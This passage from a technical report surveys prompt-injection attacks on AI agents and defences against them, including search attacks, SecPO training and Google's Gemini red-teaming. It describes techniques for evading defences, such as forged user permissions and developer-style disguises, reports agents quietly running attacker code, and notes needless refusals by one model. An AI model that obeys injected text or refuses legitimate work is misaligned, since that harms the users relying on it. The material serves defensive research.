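- The fourth family was people, who entered a public competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against the eight defences that protect agents, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The table shows seven of them applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The eighth, Meta-SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, so it appears next to the ordinary Llama model. The static test used one standard injection from AgentDojo.

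| Model and defence | Utility | Success in static test | Success of search, up to 800 tries | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks off outside text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
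| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The medians leave out cases in which the search never succeeded. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, slightly below the 5% in the table. The search raised the rate to 96%. PIGuard resisted the search best, but Gemini completed barely half as many legitimate tasks with it as without it. GPT-5 Mini, which is not in the table, was the most resistant model. With no added defence, its attack success rate rose from 0% in the static test to 75% under search.

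Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defences on different tasks. The reinforcement-learning attacker had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case they tried. RPO adds an optimised protective text to the prompt, but reinforcement-learning attacks beat it in 98% of cases and gradient-based attacks in 96%. Data Sentinel first tells a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the word. The attacker found text that passed this check and still changed the task by redefining the words the task used.

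Many successful attacks on the trained models were disguised as instructions from the system's developer. Nasr and colleagues compare this failure with that of one-step adversarial training on image classifiers. The next section covers how developers train such models and whether stronger attacks during training help.

Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker defeat it, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions again, the tool output must have caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without a description of MELON. After Nasr and colleagues provided one, the search soon wrote injections that took effect only when the agent was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

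Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to rank the defences by these figures. They tested each defence on its original benchmark where they could, using the attack they thought most likely to beat it, so scores of 96% and 100% may reflect different tasks. The figure for Protect AI also excludes some injections that its detector had made impossible to carry out. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that settle their whole plan before reading any outside text, because in most of the chosen scenarios no injection could change such a plan. The results therefore apply to defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack.

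### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered 40 challenges across ten models and five kinds of defence. At least one contestant succeeded at each challenge. Contestants saw the user's task and the attacker's task, wrote an injection and saw how the agent responded. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter injections scored more points, so contestants had a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked.

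Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 tries, and the contestants as a group succeeded in all 29. The comparison favours the contestants, because up to 500 of them worked on a scenario independently while the search ran once. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them. The third succeeded in 75%.

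The success rate per submission was often very low. Against one setting of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced it from 11.1% to 0.4%. But at 0.4% per try, 500 independent tries have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. These rates need some caution, because the mix of contestants and the amount of practice varied. For example, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard, although adding a detector probably didn't help the attackers.

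### How much should an attacker be allowed to spend?

Neither Athalye and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues put a realistic limit on the attacker's computation. One can object that this exaggerates the danger. Real attackers have limited money and patience, services can block accounts that send hundreds of strange messages, and most targets aren't worth much effort. A defence that raised the cost of an attack from a few cents to thousands of dollars would stop most criminals, yet these tests would count it as broken. Safes, by contrast, are rated by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with tools, even though any safe can be opened eventually.

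Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but only where that amount exceeds what current technology can deliver. They don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it within a day.

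The objection is valid, but it is a reason to measure how much effort an attack takes, not to assume that it takes a lot. In the AgentDojo experiments, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for every combination of model and defence. The median was 37 for Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model. That is an improvement, but an amateur could easily make 37 tries. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the search failed in 53% of cases, and the effort needed to break those is unknown. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break most of them, though they did not test this.

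If each try costs an attacker c and works with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average. At ten cents a try, lowering p from 1% to 0.1% raises the average cost from $10 to $100. That may be enough to protect an ordinary inbox but not a company's release tokens.

An attacker may also be able to reuse a successful attack. Jain and colleagues replayed, without changes, 62 input sequences that had each beaten a leading model. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they were written for, so an attacker could do most of the searching on a private copy and then send only a few messages to the real target. They worked in only 12% of trials against the other two models. This drop also shows why static tests mislead. A tester who replayed the sequences on a different model would have seen few successes, even though an attacker who adapted to that model might have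 found many more.

A report on the effort an attack takes should therefore count attempts made in rehearsal separately from those made on the live system, where someone might notice. It should also include computing costs and working time, because human and automated attempts are hard to compare. People write injections slowly but may need far fewer of them.

### What a sound evaluation must include

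Developers should begin with a claim that others could disprove. For an agent, the claim might be that an attacker who knows the defence and has 500 tries succeeds in fewer than 5% of cases, while the agent still completes 90% of its legitimate tasks. Athalye and colleagues consider a threat model convincing only if the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it.

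The attack used to test a defence has to be designed after the defence is final. If developers change the defence in response to a successful attack, they need a new attack designed against the new version, because rerunning the old one only tests whether they fixed a weakness they already knew about.

Testers should use more than one attack and count a case as lost if any of them succeeds. Two attacks that each succeed in half the cases could between them succeed in all. Jain and colleagues' three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one found alone, though with three times as many contests. The choice of attacker also made a large difference. Depending on the defender, Opus won between 14% and 21% of its contests and GPT-5.4 won between 3% and 7%, so a developer who tested only with GPT-5.4 would have thought all three defenders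 safer than they were.

Nasr and colleagues also recommend having people attack the system, with full details of its defences. They advise researchers to spend some time trying to break their own work by hand, since the designer of a defence is often best placed to see its weak points.

Testers also need evidence that their attacks work. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always fool the classifier, so anything under 100% success means the attack is faulty. The success rate should rise as the limit on changes grows, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. For a language model, a sensible equivalent is to run the same attack on the undefended model and check that more tries bring more successes.

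Researchers also need to check how attacks are scored. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning program learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, so those scores didn't measure the strength of the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in 945 contests under their main rules, and 152 under a broader rule that also counted forbidden text the defender quoted while refusing.

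Evaluations should report utility alongside the attack success rate, because a detector can lower both. They should also report results for each kind of task, since an average can hide opposite weaknesses. In one set of tests by Jain and colleagues, Opus revealed an earlier user's password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3, but Gemini accepted a research paper because of forged authority in 26 of 60 and Opus never did. A paragraph telling the models to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text reduced successful forgeries from 13 in 45 contests to none but did not affect the password leaks.

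Finally, developers should publish their code, the number of attack attempts, and the success rate as attempts increase. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as testing them. The paper also includes a checklist of common mistakes but warns against following it blindly, because an evaluation can pass every item and still be incomplete. A defence deserves some trust if it survives a serious attempt to break it, and published code lets the next attacker build on that attempt.

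## Can language models be trained to ignore injected instructions?

Developers can train a language model to ignore instructions in outside text, but attackers who kept rewording their injections used to defeat this training almost every time. SecPO, released in October 2026, has held up much better in its creators' own tests. It builds on the earlier methods StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, is the first author of the papers on all three methods.

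### A separate slot for untrusted text

Software usually passes a language model a list of messages, each with a role such as "user". StruQ (2024) puts untrusted text in its own message type. Chen and colleagues explain that a software library then joins the messages into one string and adds markers between them. A well-written library prevents outside text from closing its own message and opening a new one in the user's name. Attackers may still fool the model by writing something that resembles a marker, or by faking an answer so that the user's task seems finished.

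StruQ plants simulated injections in the slot for untrusted text and trains the model to answer the user's request instead of following them. The model learns the difference between instructions and data only from examples, so it may get unfamiliar cases wrong.

### Pairs of secure and insecure answers

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) keeps the separate slot but trains the model on pairs of answers. Each pair starts with a request and its accompanying data, taken from a public collection of ordinary instructions. The developer picks another request from the collection at random, wraps it in a fixed attack template and inserts it at the beginning or end of the data. The undefended model then supplies both answers, so nobody has to write or label anything by hand. Its answer to the original request, without the injection, is the secure one, and its answer to the injected request is the insecure one.

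StruQ's training only makes the secure answer more likely, while training on pairs also makes the insecure answer less likely. Meta-SecAlign did well on static tests, but Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded against it in 96% of cases. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that a trained attacker succeeded in 21.88% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version, on which template attacks failed completely. Chen and colleagues blame the training because its loss kept the new model close to the undefended one and its attacks were too weak.

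### A loss that held the model back

Let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with an injection. The secure answer is y⁺ and the insecure answer is y⁻. The model in training gives answer y to input x with probability π(y|x), and the undefended model, whose weights stay fixed, does so with probability π₀(y|x). Meta-SecAlign minimises a standard loss called direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

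−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x′)] − β log [π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x′)] ).

The function σ(m) is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), so −log σ(m) equals log(1 + exp(−m)), the same loss as for the cat classifier. The margin m is easier to read after some rearranging:

m = β(s − r), where s = log [π(y⁺|x′) / π(y⁻|x′)] and r = log [π₀(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x′)].

Here s measures how strongly the new model favors the secure answer over the insecure one, and r measures the same thing for the old model. The loss becomes small once s is well above r. This suits DPO's original purpose, which is to improve an already good model without changing it too much. But the old model handles injected inputs badly. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B followed at least one of six simple injections in 98.1% of test cases. If the old model strongly favors the insecure answer, r is far below zero, and the loss can become small even while the new model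 still favors the insecure answer, only less strongly.

SecPO compares the new model with the old model's behaviour on the *clean* input:

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Chen and colleagues derive this from a hypothetical ideal model that would ignore injections and answer clean inputs exactly as the old model does. It would therefore answer x′ as the old model answers x. No such model exists, but the developers can compute its answer probabilities during training because they made x′ from x and kept both.

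Suppose, for illustration, that r is −50 on the injected input and 100 on the clean one, and that β is 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used. (An answer contains many tokens, so the logarithm of its probability is often in the hundreds.) When s reaches zero, the new model gives both answers the same probability. Yet the DPO loss has already fallen to log(1 + exp(−5)), or about 0.007, so training has almost stopped. The SecPO loss is still log(1 + exp(10)), or about 10, and does not become small until s is well above 100.

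For any single example, both losses push the weights in the same direction but with different force. In the invented case, SecPO pushes about 150 times as hard as DPO. The difference is largest for injections that changed the old model's preference most, so training concentrates on those. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on the same data in the same order, DPO lowered the log-probability of the insecure answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

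They also prove that minimising the SecPO loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for secure answers while staying close to the ideal model. The proof assumes that the preferences in the training data follow a particular statistical model. They acknowledge that they have not shown this for their own preference pairs, so the case for the loss rests mainly on experiments.

### Searching for attacks during training

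SecPO also replaces the fixed templates with adversarial training. Before each update, the developers search for injections that work on the current model. They use language models for the search because projected gradient descent (PGD) needs small steps that text does not allow. An attacker model writes injections, and a judge model scores the results.

1. Take a request with its data, and choose another request at random as the injected task.
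2. Start eight separate searches. Each wraps the injected task in a different opening template, such as a claim of authority or a plea of urgency.
3. Run the model in training on all eight candidates. The judge rates from 1 to 10 how far each response goes towards the injected task, explains the score and suggests improvements.
4. The attacker reads this feedback and rewrites each candidate. Repeat for 29 more rounds, which makes 30 × 8 = 240 candidates in all.
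5. Insert the candidate with the highest score into the data, whether or not it fully succeeded, and update the weights with the SecPO loss.

The training set has 19,157 examples, so the search alone takes about 4.6 million runs of the model. The developers ran each batch's searches in parallel, so training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors.

In one training example, the user asks for a program that finds all the prime numbers in a given range, and the data gives the range as 4 to 20. The search produced an injection that repeats the user's request and then adds a note, supposedly from the system, with an instruction to give an anagram of "fire" as a final check on the answer. The secure answer contains only the program, while the insecure answer is "rife". The injected task is harmless, but the model has to learn to ignore it even when it is disguised as the last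 step of the user's task.

### What the new training achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the models with attacks they had not used in training. One is Nasr and colleagues' genetic search, again with up to 800 tries. TAP is another search with the same limit. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, then gives it ten tries per case. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B.

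| Attack | Undefended | Fixed templates, DPO loss (Meta-SecAlign) | Adversarial training, DPO loss | Adversarial training, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six static injections | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 100.0% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP, 800 tries | 100.0% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith, 10 tries | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

The three trained models score almost the same on the static test. Adversarial training with the old loss even looks slightly harmful on that test, although it cut the success rate of the genetic search by two-thirds. Switching to the new loss more than halved the remaining rate. The comparison does not include a model trained with the new loss on fixed templates, so it does not show how much the loss would achieve without the search.

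The scoring seems sound. The benchmark's own rule checks whether the response contains a keyword, so it wrongly counts "indicate" as a match for "cat". Chen and colleagues instead had three judge models vote three times each, and counted a success only if all nine votes agreed. When they checked 1,024 responses by hand, they found 67 false successes under the keyword rule and no mistakes under the nine-vote rule.

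The developers saved the injections found against Llama and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, without searching for new ones. This took seven hours on eight H200 processors. With the DPO loss, the success rate of the genetic search fell from 93.7% to 60.9%, a much smaller improvement than on Llama. This result fits the usual reason for attacking the current model during training, though the two models differ in other ways. With the SecPO loss, the rate fell to 13.3%, almost as low as on Llama.

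The protection carried over to AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel tasks described earlier, even though none of the training examples involved an agent. The genetic search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 cases. It succeeded in 81.3% of them against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign's training and 8.8% after SecPO's. The last figure is seven cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. The search succeeded in nine cases (11.3%) against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, which is too close to SecPO's result for the test to show which model is more resistant. All the Qwen runs also repeated the user's request after the data, a simple defence that did little against this attack in earlier tests.

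On DTaP, a benchmark with 1,838 usable cases of fixed but fairly strong injections, the attack success rate was 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. The SecPO model also resisted instructions written on images, though its training had included none. An adaptive attack with 1,600 tries failed on all three of its goals against the SecPO model but succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against the Meta-SecAlign version.

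SecPO's model still used outside text, although a model could get such scores by ignoring all of it. The Qwen model's average over six tests of science, mathematics and instruction following was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. It completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, up from 89.7%. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require an agent to change its plan according to what it reads, it completed 43 of 60, the same number as the undefended model. In one of these tasks, the user asked it to replace a pair of shoes if their rating was below 4.0. The model found a rating of 3.2 in the shop's data, checked the user's $100 limit and bought a better-rated pair.

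Some commercial models sacrifice more usefulness to resist injections. Claude Opus 5.0 followed only 2.2% of the DTaP injections, fewer than SecPO's model, but it also completed fewer of the legitimate tasks under attack (58.2%, compared with 74.5%). It completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues inspected those AgentDyn runs and found that Claude's needless refusals explained much of the difference.

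### What does a successful attack cost?

The attacks that still worked on AgentDojo took more effort. The table gives figures for successful attacks only.

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Median tries | Median cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | $0.43 | $0.88 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 53 | $2.56 | $5.92 |
| SecPO | 96 | $13.20 | $34.90 |

The SecPO figures are based on only seven successes. They also leave out the 73 cases in which the attacker paid for up to 800 tries and failed, so an attacker who can't tell in advance which cases will work should expect to pay more per success. On the other hand, the prices are for the expensive attacking model that Nasr and colleagues chose. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the search that uses cheaper models. Running 800 tries on all 80 cases with that version cost less than $200, or about $2.50 a case. They don't report how often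 it succeeds against SecPO. If it works nearly as well, the cost will deter few attackers, and the number of cases in which the search fails matters more.

### Where SecPO's protection ends

SecPO assumes that the surrounding software marks which text the model should trust. Chen and colleagues argue that the distinction is clear in most real cases, such as between a user's command and a stranger's email, though Cline's workflow got it wrong.

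Labels also don't help when a user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. SecPO trains the model to ignore all injected instructions. Chen and colleagues say it remains an open problem to have a model follow such instructions only when they are consistent with the user's request.

They also trained and tested the Qwen model with its reasoning switched off, although many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Some evidence suggests that the saved injections help reasoning models too. SecOPD, another method from an overlapping team, trains reasoning models differently. When the researchers replaced its original injections with those from SecPO, the attack success rate on DTaP fell from 48.4% to 15.5% with reasoning switched on.

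Chen and colleagues examined the attacks that still succeeded, seven on AgentDojo and 140 on DTaP, and found that many presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one DTaP case, the user asked the model to repair a software environment. A project file contained the false claim that the tests would pass only if the model also wrote and ran a helper program that used an outdated and insecure method of scrambling data. The model wrote the program and ran it. In 75 of the 140 DTaP successes, the model also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

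All of these results come from SecPO's developers, and their paper reports no human red-teaming. This gap matters because contestants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues succeeded where the search attack had failed. The two studies are also not independent, since Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote both papers. A researcher from the earlier study confirmed that the new team had reproduced the search attack correctly.

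The three main attacks learn from the target's responses, but all are general methods that predate SecPO. An attacker who exploited the weakness Chen and colleagues describe by disguising every injection as a required step might do better. Two attacks that use the model's weights gave mixed results on Llama. With adversarial training, replacing DPO with SecPO lowered the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 8.7% to 5.8%, but raised that of an attack that imitates the markers between messages from 9.7% to 10.6%. The developers have released the weights, training data and attack code, so outsiders can run their own tests.

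### Other ways to train

ARLAS, a method from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to produce its training attacks. According to Chen and colleagues, its reported security gain on AgentDojo was only about 1%, even against weak static attacks. This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to find training attacks, since ARLAS and SecPO also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because training an attacker alongside the model takes more computation than most researchers have. The next section describes GPT-Red, which was developed by OpenAI, a company with enough computation for this approach.

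Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, change the wrong answers in the training pairs instead of searching for better-worded injections. In one of their examples, the user asks whether a forecast is for sunny weather, and the correct answer is "True". A typical Meta-SecAlign pair contains an unrelated injected task, such as a multiplication whose answer is "98". A model can learn to reject "98" just because it doesn't fit the question. LocalAlign uses a language model to generate an injected task whose answer is wrong but close to the correct one, such as "False", so the model being trained can no longer rely on the form of the answer. Pairs whose answers are closest get the most weight in training.

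This takes one extra run of a language model per example. Gong and colleagues estimate that a gradient-guided search for injection wording would multiply the computation needed for training by more than 10,000, so they left the wording alone. On Qasper, a dataset of questions about research papers, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against their method, compared with 45.0% against Meta-SecAlign. When the attackers adapted, the rates were 9.0% and 56.0%. Their tests used templates, a gradient-based attack and adaptive variants of both, so the results are not comparable with SecPO's, which came from attacks that searched over 800 tries. But SecPO also has the problem they identified. In the 481 DTaP cases where the injection concerned the same subject as the user's task, SecPO's model failed in 12.3%, compared with 7.6% overall.

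Activation consistency training works inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train the model so that its activations on an injected input match those of the old model on the clean input. The loss is

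Σ ‖h(x′)[ℓ, t] − h₀(x)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where h stands for the new model's activations and h₀ for the old model's. The sum runs over every layer ℓ and over the tokens t that both inputs have in common at the end. There are usually about six of these, and they mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer.

Like SecPO, this method takes the old model's behaviour on the clean input as its target. But it doesn't need sample answers, which helps with reasoning models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens. Shah and colleagues compared it with training the model to reproduce the old model's complete answer, including the reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, attacks in one static test succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on answers and 29.6% after training on activations. Against an attacker trained on the defended model, training on activations did better,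 and attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after training on answers.

In those adaptive tests, the attacker had only eight tries per case and merely had to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. Neither method held up well on Gemma-4-E4B, one of the five models tested. Shah and colleagues did not test agents, so their method cannot yet be ranked against SecPO.

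Activation training did better against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues paired openly harmful requests with disguised versions and trained the model to process both the same way. A trained attacker had succeeded almost every time against the undefended models, but after this training its success rate was close to zero on three of the five models. The researchers also replaced a model's reasoning with text that ended in a decision to comply with the harmful request. Models trained on activations still tended to refuse, while models trained on complete answers often complied. This suggests that activation training affects the decision to refuse before the reasoning starts.

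Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it attacks them. The developer searches for a small change to the activations that makes a harmful answer likely, then trains the model to answer safely anyway. Like the embedding attacks described earlier, this avoids a search for text, but there may be no prompt that produces the altered activations. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method made language models more resistant to persistent harmful behaviour. Newer work combines attacks on a model's internal numbers with attacks in ordinary text. It is still uncertain how well latent adversarial training resists the strongest adaptive attackers. Circuit Breakers, another defence that retrains activations, failed every time against Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker.

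### Can an injection be impossible to recognise?

SecPO and the other methods against prompt injection teach a model not to obey instructions in the wrong part of its input. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this training addresses a shrinking share of the problem. Suppose an agent handles travel refunds and receives an emailed claim that mentions the department head's approval. The email contains no suspicious command, but the agent still has to determine whether the approval is genuine. It will refuse honest claims if it disregards such statements and pay dishonest ones if it accepts them.

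Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. They apply the same questions to an agent's actions. An attacker can supply a false answer to any of these questions, such as a forged sender or an invented policy.

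Their proof considers two possible situations. In one, the approval is real and paying is right. In the other, an attacker has forged it and paying is wrong. The agent sees exactly the same thing in both, including the results of any checks it can make. If it pays with probability p in one situation, it must therefore pay with probability p in the other. Its chance of falling for the forgery is p and its chance of refusing the honest claim is 1 − p, so

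p + (1 − p) = 1,

and at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. Training can change p, but no amount of it can reduce the sum.

The mathematics is correct, and it would also apply to a human clerk. Its practical relevance depends on whether two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove they exist for any particular system, and that a reliable check removes the problem. For example, if the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, the two situations no longer look the same. They argue only that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of claims, while each check covers only some of them.

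Their experiments separately show that current models are easily deceived. They built an email assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its user asked only for something like a summary. An attacking model then wrote emails to try to make the assistant send a message, with three runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, usually by including a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. Unoptimised emails succeeded in 0.67%. The best attacks also worked unchanged on other companies' models, at rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

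But the user had not authorised any sending, so the right decision was always not to send. An assistant that sent messages only when the user's request called for it would have resisted all these attacks without blocking any legitimate messages in the test. The instructions had also told the assistant to judge for itself what was appropriate and not to ask the user first. These failures are therefore errors of judgement that better training or a simple rule might prevent, and they don't demonstrate the unavoidable trade-off in the proof. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 34% of scenarios, but it sent none when the user added that such messages needed approval.

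More worryingly for the methods described here, they also found that Llama 3.3 70B sent more unauthorised replies after training with Meta-SecAlign's method. Given a read-only request, the ordinary model replied to about half of the test emails, and the trained version replied to 85% to 88%. The trained version was also worse at warning the user. When asked to flag suspicious content in 4,300 emails with injections, it flagged only 54.6%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model, though neither obeyed the injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught the model to suppress its response to typical injections rather than to judge what the user had authorised. They did not test SecPO. Its shoe ratings example shows that it can use outside facts, but not that it can tell true ones from false.

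Attackers can already exploit false facts in real products. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted misleading data instead of instructions. They could make Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, click where they chose, and could get coding agents including Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code. Chen and colleagues expect such attacks to become more common. They give the example of a false bug report that leads an agent to install a harmful package without telling it to.

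When an agent can't check a claim, its developer still has some choice about which error to risk. Suppose one approval in 1,000 is forged, and paying a forged claim does as much harm as refusing 100 honest ones. Paying every claim then does about a tenth as much harm as refusing them all. But attackers who learn of this policy will send more forgeries, and once more than about one approval in 100 is forged, refusing them all does less harm. If the agent can ask the department head, it avoids both errors, but someone then has to answer its questions.

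## How do developers attack their own models and retrain them?

SecPO's developers trained their models once and released them. A company with an agent in daily use has to keep going, because attackers change their methods and each new model can have new weaknesses. He and colleagues describe purple-teaming as common practice in industry. It works as a cycle:

1. Red-teamers attack the current model in a simulated environment with invented users, emails and files.
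2. They keep every injection that worked, along with the user's task and the attacker's task.
3. The developer trains the model on these examples, so that it learns to ignore the injection and finish the user's task.
4. Testers attack the new model using methods, tools and tasks that were not part of the training.
5. The team starts again with the new model, since attacks on the old one no longer show where it is weak.

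Developers once attacked their models mostly by hand. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's staff found the first successful injections against Gemini this way, but soon could not keep up with new versions of the model. They now use programs to write the attacks, while people choose the scenarios and decide what counts as success. The same people often work on both attack and defence. In the Google project, Sharon Lin designed the attack data and also invented defences, while Chongyang Shi helped fit the work into Gemini's regular training.

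### What a developer can see

An outside attacker usually sees only what an agent does, while a developer can also read its hidden reasoning, which OpenAI, for example, does not show to users. If an injected email fails, the reasoning may show whether the model recognised the attack, never read the email, or was about to comply but hesitated over the address. Each of these calls for a different next attempt. Developers can also look up the probability of each token in the model's answer, so they can tell when an attack is getting closer to working. They can rerun the agent from the same point as often as they like without having their account blocked.

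This advantage is somewhat smaller than it looks. Outsiders can sometimes estimate token probabilities indirectly, for instance by misusing a service that lets customers fine-tune a model, so Shi and colleagues let some of their simulated attackers see these probabilities. Developers also search only scenarios that someone on the team has thought of.

### Google's tests of Gemini

In the scenarios that Shi and colleagues report, the attacker wants a piece of private information, such as a passport number, that came up earlier in the user's conversation. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the injection has to work on as many conversations as possible. In symbols, the attacker looks for the injection d that maximises

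E[ A(M(u, p, d), p) ].

Here u is the user's request, p is the private information and M is the model's output. A equals 1 if that output calls a tool that sends p to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E averages over the users and private information the attacker might encounter. The team approximated this average with 2,000 invented conversations for each scenario and kept 500 of them for scoring.

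An attack success rate of 70% in these tests means that one fixed injection worked on 70% of unseen conversations. The attacker may practice thousands of times beforehand but gets only one try at each unseen conversation. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, allowed their search up to 800 tries at each case.

The team used three programs to find injections:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model writes an injection, Gemini returns the probability that it would make the harmful call, and another model suggests improvements.
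- Beam search starts with a plain request and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise the probability.
- TAP sees only Gemini's output. The team first had a judge model rate how close each response came to success, but the judge had trouble with near misses. For example, Gemini often sent the email with the word "PLACEHOLDER" where the secret should have been. They replaced the rating with a count of the edits needed to turn the response into the intended call.

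At least one of these programs had a success rate above 70% in every scenario against a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences. Building a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues made training data by feeding the successful injections to a fourth program, which rewrote them into many thousands of variants for new situations. To get examples of good behaviour, they added a warning after the outside text telling the model not to reveal private information, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A separate model then compared each answer with the user's request, without seeing the outside text, and the team discarded answers that the request could not explain. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the rest and added some reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

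The table shows the success rates of new attacks designed against each model, with a passport number as the target.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

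The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. But a real attacker would choose the best method, and TAP still succeeded on nearly every conversation that involved the calendar. Its best injections also took fewer queries to find on Gemini 2.5 (2,160) than on Gemini 2.0 (2,700 and 4,320).

Training worked best against the random strings that beam search produces and less well against attacks in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues think this is probably because Gemini 2.5 is the more capable model. They had noticed with earlier versions that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

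Before attacking Gemini 2.5 directly, the team ran a static test of 1,799 prompts with injections designed for Gemini 2.0, using tools that the training had left out. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive tests, which targeted that model directly.

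Testing only with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the defended model, can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks did worse than older ones in 8 of 24 combinations. They suspect that something like gradient masking is the cause. A careful tester therefore runs both older and adaptive attacks.

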